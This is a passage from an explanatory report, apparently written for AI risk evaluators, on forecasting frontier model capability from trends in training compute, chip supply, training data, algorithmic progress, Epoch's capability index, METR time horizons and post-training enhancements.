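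The company-level trend up to 2024 was less unusual. For the top models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI found growth of 5.3, 4.9 and 7.1 times a year. The intervals are wide, and OpenAI's runs from 2.5 to 10.2. For OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, the estimate was 10.9, but a handful of releases from one company can't provide a reliable growth rate, and the interval was 4 to 63.

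### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can increase the compute of a run by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each of these for frontier models since 2018:

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |

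Because the three factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated from the logarithm of its growth rate. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The product of the three rates is 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch AI found by fitting total compute directly. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, since developers disclose chip counts for some models and training times for others. For models with all three figures, the combined rate was 4.3.

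Utilization may also have improved. Among the 22 models with an estimate, it rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown because the sample was small. In the top five models, extra chips accounted for nearly half of the growth.

The breakdown helps a forecaster because the three sources face different limits. Developers can buy more chips as long as they have the money and manufacturers have the supply. Faster chips depend on new hardware generations. The length of training runs has an economic limit, which the largest developers may reach soon.

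### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A developer that starts a long run commits itself to the methods and, largely, the chips available at the start. A competitor that waits can begin with better ones. Suppose that better methods and hardware together make each month of training more valuable by a constant percentage, at a continuous rate g per year. A run that must finish on a given date and lasts L years then yields a result proportional to:

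L × e^(−gL)

The first factor rises as the run gets longer, and the second falls because the run has to start earlier. Their product is highest when L equals 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that training methods improve threefold each year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. That makes g equal to ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4, and the best length 0.71 years. This matches Epoch's central estimate of 8.6 months (interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). If methods improved sixfold each year, the best length would fall to less than six months.

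Training times for the five largest language models at any given time have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI projects that they will reach the limit of about nine months around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. At least one notable model has already trained for that long. The longest run in the 2023 sample that Clancy and Naugle compiled lasted 6,528 hours, or nearly nine months. Their longest run in 2025 lasted 3,240 hours, about half the limit, but only 13 models that year had a known training time.

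If run lengths stop growing and nothing else changes, growth in compute falls from 5 to about 3.6 times a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, perhaps spread across several data centres. They can also add chips partway through a run, so a long run isn't limited to the cluster it started on.

### The supply of chips

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, after growing roughly 6 times in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

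Spending figures support the rate of 2.5. Epoch AI reports that the large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. A dollar spent on chips has also bought about 49% more performance each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.49 gives about 2.5.

Training runs have been growing faster than this supply because they have become longer and have taken a growing share of the world's chips. The computing power the largest run uses at any moment has grown about 3.6 times a year, so its share of each year's new supply has grown by roughly 40% annually. Data centres have kept up so far. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3 times a year.

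The largest known site is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, it could perform about 4.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. That is slightly more than the trend predicts for November 2026, so an on-trend run was physically possible but would have required the whole site for three months. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so outsiders can already see many of the sites where developers could train the largest models of 2028.

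For a more distant limit, Clancy and Naugle cite an Epoch estimate that a single data centre drawing 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach the lower figure in mid-2027 and the upper one in mid-2029.

### Company spending and the final run

The leading companies are growing faster than the chip industry. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Because the chips also improved, computing power rose about 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s to 1.74 million. Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure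 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

The cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Better performance per dollar accounts for most of the gap between that figure and the fivefold annual growth in compute. But a dollar doesn't always buy more computing power than it did the year before. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the rental price of a chip-hour had risen by around 30% that year. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for capacity at xAI's data centres, possibly well above the usual price.

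Companies can increase their compute faster than the industry as a whole only while they can take a larger share of chips from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, continued fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

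Financing may become difficult before then. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. They would then need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings.

A developer can still enlarge one run without acquiring any chips, because final training runs receive a small part of its compute. In 2024, they accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If final runs still received a tenth of research compute, they received about 5% of the total. Raising that share to 10% would double their compute, which equals five months of growth on the current trend. OpenAI would have to take this compute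 from experiments or from serving customers, and it could do so only a few times. For an evaluator, however, this means that a single successor could be trained with compute well above the trend even if the supply of chips slows.

The main limits give quite different waiting times for a run ten times as large as today's largest:

| What happens next | Growth per year | Time to a tenfold increase |
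|---|---|---|
| The trend since 2020 continues | 5 | 17 months |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.6 | 22 months |
| Runs also grow no faster than chip supply | 2.5 | 30 months |

Growth would still be very rapid in the slowest case. The wait would be about a year longer, so an evaluator who is unsure which case applies loses little by planning for the fastest.

### Training data

Developers have also trained their models on much more text. For models without experts, the formula from the previous section gives the number of training tokens as training compute divided by 6 times the number of parameters.

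| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 0.29 trillion | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,600 |

From GPT-3 to either of the later models, the number of tokens grew by a factor of 2.6 to 2.7 a year. This comparison, like the earlier example with four models, has too few points to establish a trend, but it gives a sense of the pace.

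Clancy and Naugle's medians for training set size are even more erratic than their medians for compute. The median grew by a factor of 91 between 2023 and 2024 and by a factor of 2.1 the following year, when it reached 14.8 trillion. The mean grew more steadily, by factors of 2.3 and then 1.8. The paper gives these sizes in FLOP, but they are almost certainly token counts or something similar. The largest value for 2025 is 3.6 × 10¹³, which exactly matches the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for Qwen3, and even the smallest training run in the paper's compute figures for that year took about 270 million times that many operations.

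For a fixed amount of compute, a developer must choose between a larger model and more data. DeepMind researchers reported in 2022 that the best results came from about 20 tokens per parameter, and that model size and data should grow in proportion. Under that rule, a developer with five times as much compute would train a model 2.2 times as large on 2.2 times as many tokens. GPT-3 had far too little data by this standard. Recent models have much more than the rule suggests, partly because the rule covers only the cost of training. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, so a company with many customers can save money by training a small model for longer than the rule recommends. Qwen3's ratio of tokens to parameters looks especially extreme because it counts only active parameters; with all 235 billion, the ratio is about 150.

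### How much text is left

Clancy and Naugle quote an Epoch estimate that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens of text, images, video and audio will be available for training. If training sets keep growing 2.6 times a year from 36 trillion tokens in 2025, they will reach the lower figure in about two and a half years and the upper one in six to seven years. Text written by people makes up only part of this stock. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that about 300 trillion tokens of such text were publicly available, give or take a factor of about three. At the same growth rate, a single training set would reach that size in a little over two years. Developers can't use all of this text, because they filter out low-quality and corrupted material.

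The same estimate converts the stock into 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP of training. At fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, training compute would reach the lower end in mid-2028. But the conversion assumes very large models. Using 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train on 400 trillion tokens implies a model with 25 trillion parameters, or 16 tokens per parameter. A model with 22 billion active parameters would need only 5.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same tokens, roughly a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. How soon data becomes scarce therefore depends heavily on the size of the models developers train. Developers can also reuse text, which adds compute without using up more of the stock.

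### Synthetic text and practice tasks

Developers can supplement human writing with text from other models. Distillation from a stronger model needs comparatively little text. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models for distillation. Even if each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion, less than a thousandth of Qwen3's training set. Such data would add very little to a count of training tokens, although it might greatly affect the new model's abilities.

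Some synthetic text gets into training sets by accident. The testing company Andon Labs found that GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu consider this very weak evidence of deliberate distillation, because the model may have learned it from AI-written pages on the web. As such pages multiply, a developer who collects more web text can't assume that people wrote all of it.

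Reinforcement learning makes token counts even less informative. The developer supplies problems and a way to check the answers, and the model produces most of the text. Suppose a company writes a million programming problems of 500 tokens each, and a model with 22 billion active parameters makes 100 attempts at each, using 20,000 tokens per attempt. The problems contain 500 million tokens, and the attempts contain 2 trillion. Generating the attempts takes 2 FLOP per active parameter per token and training on them takes another 6, for a total of 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 7% of the compute used to pre-train Qwen3, while the problems are about 0.001% of the size of its training set.

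In this kind of training, developers need problems with answers they can check, and public estimates of the stock of text don't count those. Programming suits it well because a computer can run the code and test the result. A company that adds a large set of security exercises could make its model much better at breaking into networks without noticeably changing its token count or its place on the compute trend.

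## Converting compute growth into capability growth

Compute matters to evaluators because it affects how capable the next model will be. Researchers can estimate that effect by predicting from the training run how much better the model should be, or by measuring finished models directly. The first method has become less reliable since developers began shifting compute into reinforcement learning.

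### Smooth loss, abrupt success

In pre-training, a language model predicts each next token, and its loss measures how far off the predictions are. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Researchers describe the relationship with formulas called scaling laws, of which the simplest is:

loss = floor + k × compute^(−b)

The floor is the loss that no amount of training can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sets it at 1.9 for its experiments. Suppose a model's loss starts at 2.9 and b is 0.15. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the distance to the floor by 29%, so loss falls to 2.6, then 2.4, then 2.25.

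Evaluators care about success at whole tasks, which can rise much more suddenly than accuracy at each step. Suppose a network intrusion takes 50 steps and a single mistake ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 8%, at 98% in 36% and at 99% in 61%. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, which makes the rise less sudden. Still, several generations of models may fail a test made of long tasks before later models start to succeed at many of them.

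Because the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty, its average score rises along an S-shaped curve instead of jumping all at once. A forecaster who sees only the first, flat part of the curve has little evidence for predicting the rest.

### Effective compute

Developers also learn to get more out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date

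If a developer uses 5 times as much compute as a year earlier, and its methods need only a third as much for the same result, the new run is equivalent to using 15 times as much compute with the old methods. At those rates, this effective compute grows 225-fold in two years. It grows tenfold in about 10 months, compared with 17 months for training compute alone.

The factor of 3 is a historical estimate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues derived from several hundred language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). Gundlach and colleagues quote the total gain from that work as 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3.5 times a year from the length of the software tasks that models can complete. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and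 colleagues (2025) used scores from many benchmarks and estimated about 6 times a year, with a range of 1 to 50.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute per year, if compute grows 5x | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3 | 15x | 10 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 (2–37) | 18x | 10 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | 30x | 8 months |

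The central estimates of algorithmic progress give similar waiting times, but the ranges around them include very different ones. A tenfold increase in effective compute takes 17 months with no algorithmic progress and 5 months if algorithmic efficiency improves 50-fold a year.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain experimentally. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer, such as a newer way of encoding word order, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The combined gain over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains gives a higher figure, 21.7-fold, because the improvements partly overlap.

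Gundlach and colleagues attribute the missing gains to methods that save more compute in larger runs. At a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM. At a better level it needed 29 times less, and by extrapolation the advantage was about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. A second gain came from adopting DeepMind's 2022 rule for balancing model size and data, which also helps more at larger scales. The researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

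The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models the results are extended to, so the exact figures deserve little confidence. But the mechanism would help explain why the estimates differ. Efficiency measured against the LSTM will improve for as long as compute grows, even if nobody invents anything, while efficiency measured against an early transformer may barely improve over the same years. The mechanism would also mean that multiplying 5 by 3 wrongly treats the two factors as independent, because some of the threefold gain would stop if compute stopped growing.

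Estimates also differ in what they count as performance. Those based on tasks and benchmarks include what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pre-training, while those based on pre-training loss leave it out. Estimates from historical data can also credit better methods with gains that came from more compute, or the reverse, because newer models tend to have both. Gundlach and colleagues cite a correction by Whitfill for this bias, which may cut the historical total by a factor of ten. Spread over eleven years, that would lower the yearly rate only from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 2.

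Much higher figures usually describe catch-up progress, which is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that another model already has. A December 2025 analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI, estimated that this compute falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Followers have an advantage over leaders because they know which methods worked and can train on a leader's outputs without counting the leader's compute as their own.

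Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls vary enormously when they are based on single pairs of models. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index about eight and a half months later, with roughly a seventh of the estimated compute, which implies a fall of about 15 times a year. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4 less than seven months after its release, with an eighty-sixth of the estimated compute, which implies a fall of over 3,000 times a year. The second rate is not credible, because the compute estimate for Grok 4 is highly uncertain, xAI may have used its compute poorly, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks.

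The lower rates, 3 to 6 times a year, are the appropriate ones for forecasting a frontier developer's next model. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for marginal risk, because it affects how soon a freely available model will match the assessed one. At a catch-up rate of 16 to 60 times a year, the compute needed to match the assessed model falls tenfold in 7 to 10 months.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

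GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train. OpenAI previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that new post-training techniques for reasoning models let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch based this estimate on limited data, and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

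At first, the new techniques also improved models with little extra compute. When post-training uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it adds only 2% to the total compute of the run. Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training, which would have nearly tripled the total.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5, or trained a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of trial and error, and each trial costs more on a larger model. It also requires problems and data that take months to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Lower serving costs may also have played a part, though Epoch is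 unsure how much. OpenAI hasn't published its reasons, so Epoch is inferring them from costs and circumstances.

GPT-5's final training run used less compute than its predecessor's, but the model may still have taken more compute to develop once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Most of the state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year. The largest models were often not the best ones. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5, by Epoch's estimates, but scores three points lower.

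This kind of saving can't continue for long. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training after eight months, and further increases would then noticeably enlarge the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models under that name, but there is no public compute figure, so outsiders can't check the prediction. An evaluator who waited for a model trained with more compute than GPT-4.5 before testing again would have missed GPT-5.

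### How Epoch AI builds its capability index

Measuring finished models avoids the problem of hidden training runs, but a single benchmark can only compare models within a narrow range of ability. Below that range every model scores close to 0%, and above it every model scores close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be compared on this scale if enough other models have taken both tests.

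Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model to a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a score of 72% corresponds to a capability of about 150. Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together by fitting them to the whole table of scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

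The slopes explain why some benchmark scores rise suddenly while the index rises steadily. On ARC-AGI, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a benchmark of the same difficulty with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, the best score goes from 20% to 80% in 11 months on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

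Ho and colleagues fitted the original version of the index to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or compute figures. The steady rise in capability over time is therefore a result rather than an assumption, and researchers can compare the index with compute without the circularity that comes from estimating compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's blog post about the paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calls the work "just an early attempt". Google DeepMind funded the work and some of its researchers took part, although Epoch runs the index independently.

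### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI calculated the current growth rate from 13 reasoning models that each set a record score on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line through their scores rises by 14 points a year. A line through ten earlier or non-reasoning record holders, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year. Extending the steeper line to 1 January 2027 gives a score of 170, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model.

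The contrast between 14 and 6 points a year depends partly on how Epoch sorted the models. Both groups include models from late 2024 and early 2025, and when GPT-4.5 came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 8 points above the other. A straight line from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 gives about 11 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that growth had almost doubled but placed the change in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. For planning, 14 is the better figure because it describes recent growth and is less likely to lead an evaluator to underestimate future growth.

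A family of models trained with the same methods gives a rough idea of how many of those points come from compute. Meta trained the three main Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so their compute follows from the number of parameters and the 15.6 trillion training tokens:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 7.5 × 10²³ | 115.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 125.5 |
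| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the index rises by 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute. The rise is almost 11 points per tenfold increase between the smallest and middle models, and fewer than 5 between the middle and largest. At these rates, fivefold annual growth in compute adds between 3 and 8 points a year, and the other 6 to 11 of the 14 points would come from better methods and post-training. This estimate is crude because the 90% interval for the smallest model's score is 17 points wide, and a developer that also trained its larger models on more text would probably have gained more between the middle and largest models.

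GPT-5 scores 24 points higher than GPT-4 with about three times the estimated compute. At the same rate of 8 points per tenfold increase, the extra compute accounts for only about 4 of those points.

### Scores before and after November 2026

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI announced a new way of calculating the ECI. The old procedure searched for the single set of values with the smallest squared errors, and Epoch used the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty. The new procedure is Bayesian. It starts with a very wide range of possible values for each model and benchmark, then calculates how probable each value is given the scores. A model's published ECI is now the average of the resulting distribution, with a 90% interval around it. The procedure also estimates how noisy each benchmark is and gives noisier ones less influence. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be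 included.

Scores from before and after the change come from different calculations, so the difference between them reflects the change in method as well as progress. Even under the old method, scores changed whenever Epoch added data. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.99 points in one of Epoch's tables and 153.06 in a later one, a difference equal to 24 days of growth at the frontier. An evaluator comparing two models should take both scores from the same table and keep a copy of it.

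Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two reference models, have no uncertainty in the index because Epoch fixes their scores by definition. If GPT-5 got better results on some benchmark, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would shift instead.

The growth rate of 14 points a year has not yet been re-estimated with the new procedure. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed it on 5 November, but the analysis behind it used scores downloaded on 1 September. The new intervals will probably matter more to evaluators than any small change in that rate. In the September data, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 ran from 159.3 to 165.8, a width of 6.5 points, or more than five months of growth at that rate.

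### Abilities that one number hides

A general index can hide the particular skills that a company needs to know about when deciding whether its model can help attackers. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. The index can also give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity score is closer to what an evaluator of network attacks needs.

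*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent reworking of the index, splits it into four abilities and adds results from people. By the summer of 2026, the best models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and were reaching the level of skilled generalists at agentic tasks, in which a model takes many actions on its own. Human experts were still ahead on abstract puzzles. The results are somewhat unstable because four of the ten runs settled on a different solution that moves the dates by months or years.

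High scores also don't guarantee good work. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index.

The index becomes less precise at the top, because a nearly saturated benchmark gives little information about how much better one model is than another. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a toy calculation in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath determines a model's ECI to within 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points.

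### Measuring capability in hours of work

METR's time horizon expresses a model's capability as a length of human working time. METR has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes them. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. A model with a horizon of two hours fails half the tasks that take a person two hours, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter.

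The index and the time horizon show much the same trend on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicted the logarithm of its time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days. *General capability*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the index's straight line and the time horizon's exponential curve therefore show the same progress on different vertical axes. Neither graph can settle whether AI progress is "really" linear or exponential. The choice of scale matters less for an evaluator, as long as the safety margin and the growth rate use the same one.

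METR's estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from 89 to 207 days, depending on the period, and the shortest is for models released since 2024. The horizon grows about 17-fold in a year if it doubles every 89 days, and 3.4-fold if it doubles every 207 days. Models would manage tasks ten times as long in under ten months at the faster rate and in almost two years at the slower one.

METR's time-horizon measurements also become unreliable above about 16 hours because its current tasks are not long enough. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 65% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in a test, extending the fitted curve to a 50% success rate gives a horizon of 48 hours. If the model instead completes 75% of the 16-hour tasks, the same method gives 256 hours. If the test has ten 16-hour tasks, one extra success could account for the difference.

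METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol run from 11 hours to over 270 hours. That range spans more than four doublings, which would take over a year at the fastest rate of progress and two and a half years at the slowest. A range this wide can support the claim that the model handles tasks of several hours, but not an estimate of how close it is to handling tasks that take a month.

### If compute growth slows

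Chip supply and financing may soon slow the growth of compute, as the limits in the previous section suggest. Whitfill and colleagues argue that capability growth would slow in proportion. Their argument starts from two assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also use compute. If a company's computing power grows more slowly, it has less to train with and also discovers fewer improvements, so both parts of effective compute suffer. Because horizons and research compute each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, the model then implies:

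future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

All the growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the growth of compute means going from 5 times a year to 2.2. If total research compute slowed as much as the largest training runs might, the doubling times would lengthen as follows:

| Compute growth per year | Doubling time, if now 89 days | Doubling time, if now 207 days |
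|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89 days | 207 days |
| 3.6 | 112 days | 260 days |
| 2.5 | 156 days | 364 days |

Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in the press, in which growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Longer horizons are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

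One test of part of the theory compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since methods stay the same within each family while compute varies. Horizons rose at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, lengthening by a factor of about 2.8 for each tenfold increase. The evidence is thin because it covers only two families and most of the horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. The trend also flattens somewhat for the largest models. If the flattening is real, a slowdown in compute growth would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

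GPT-5 fits the theory because the theory uses a company's total research compute, which rose even though the final training run shrank. Recent growth in time horizons fits less well. If each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon 2.8 times, then 15-fold annual growth in effective compute doubles the horizon about every 206 days, close to METR's slowest estimate. A doubling time of 89 days would require effective compute to grow more than 500-fold a year. Either reasoning models changed how compute turns into longer horizons, or the fastest estimate overstates the growth. The first explanation looks more likely because the index also sped up in the same period, while growth in the world's supply of new AI chips was slowing. A steady ratio between compute and capability is therefore a doubtful basis for a forecast.

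The most consequential assumption is that researchers' labour does not limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by including OpenAI's staff, which has grown about 1.6 times a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI systems could increase the supply of research labour much faster than hiring does. If that supply grew fivefold a year, the same formula would give a slowdown of only about a third. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the extreme case, in which AI systems improve their own software fast enough to make extra compute unnecessary. To extend an assessment safely, an evaluator would need to see the horizon's growth slow in newly released models, not just slower compute growth.

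## Measuring what a released model gains without new weights

Slower growth in training compute would do little to stop people from getting more out of models that are already released. Evaluators can estimate these gains by keeping the weights fixed and changing the prompts, tools, harness or inference budget.

### How the same weights do more

A model's weights determine how likely it is to write each token next, given the preceding text. Whoever runs the model controls that text, how long the model may write, and what happens to the output. A prompt with solved examples, or a request to reason step by step, changes the text. Tools add information the model could not have produced alone, such as the result of running a program. A harness can feed error messages back to the model.

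Users can also generate many answers and choose one. If each attempt at a task has an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes on a given problem. An average of 5% could mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, and then repeated attempts wouldn't help. The user must also recognise the right answer, which is easy when breaking into a computer, because the user can see whether an attempt worked, but hard when seeking medical advice.

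The other use of a larger inference budget is to make attempts longer, but a long attempt can exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Many harnesses handle this with context compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary that the model writes.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A five-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a five-point gain on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed converting both into training compute. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique:

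compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the training compute of the model that uses the technique, and C′ is the compute a model without it would need to reach the same score.

One of their examples involves a verifier, a second model that rates candidate solutions to mathematics problems. Researchers trained one verifier on human judgements of every step in a solution, instead of only on whether the final answer was right. The score rose by 8 points. With the ordinary verifier, a model that had about 200 times as much pre-training compute scored 20 points higher than the smaller one. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, 8 points are two-fifths of the way from the small model to the large one:

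200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Better feedback for the verifier was therefore worth about eight times as much training compute on that benchmark.

The result depends heavily on the slope of the line. If 200 times the compute had added only 4 points, the same 8-point improvement would count as a gain of 200², or 40,000. A very high figure may simply mean that extra training does little to raise scores on that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning and voting on a mathematics benchmark, and suspected that the straight line was a bad fit. The measure also doesn't work if no model can do the task without the technique. For example, a model with no access to a computer can't run a program, however much compute was used to train it.

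### Five kinds of technique in 2023

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They took published results for models of the time, such as GPT-3, and sorted the techniques into five classes. The table gives one example of each:

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
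| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on programming | none | 80x |
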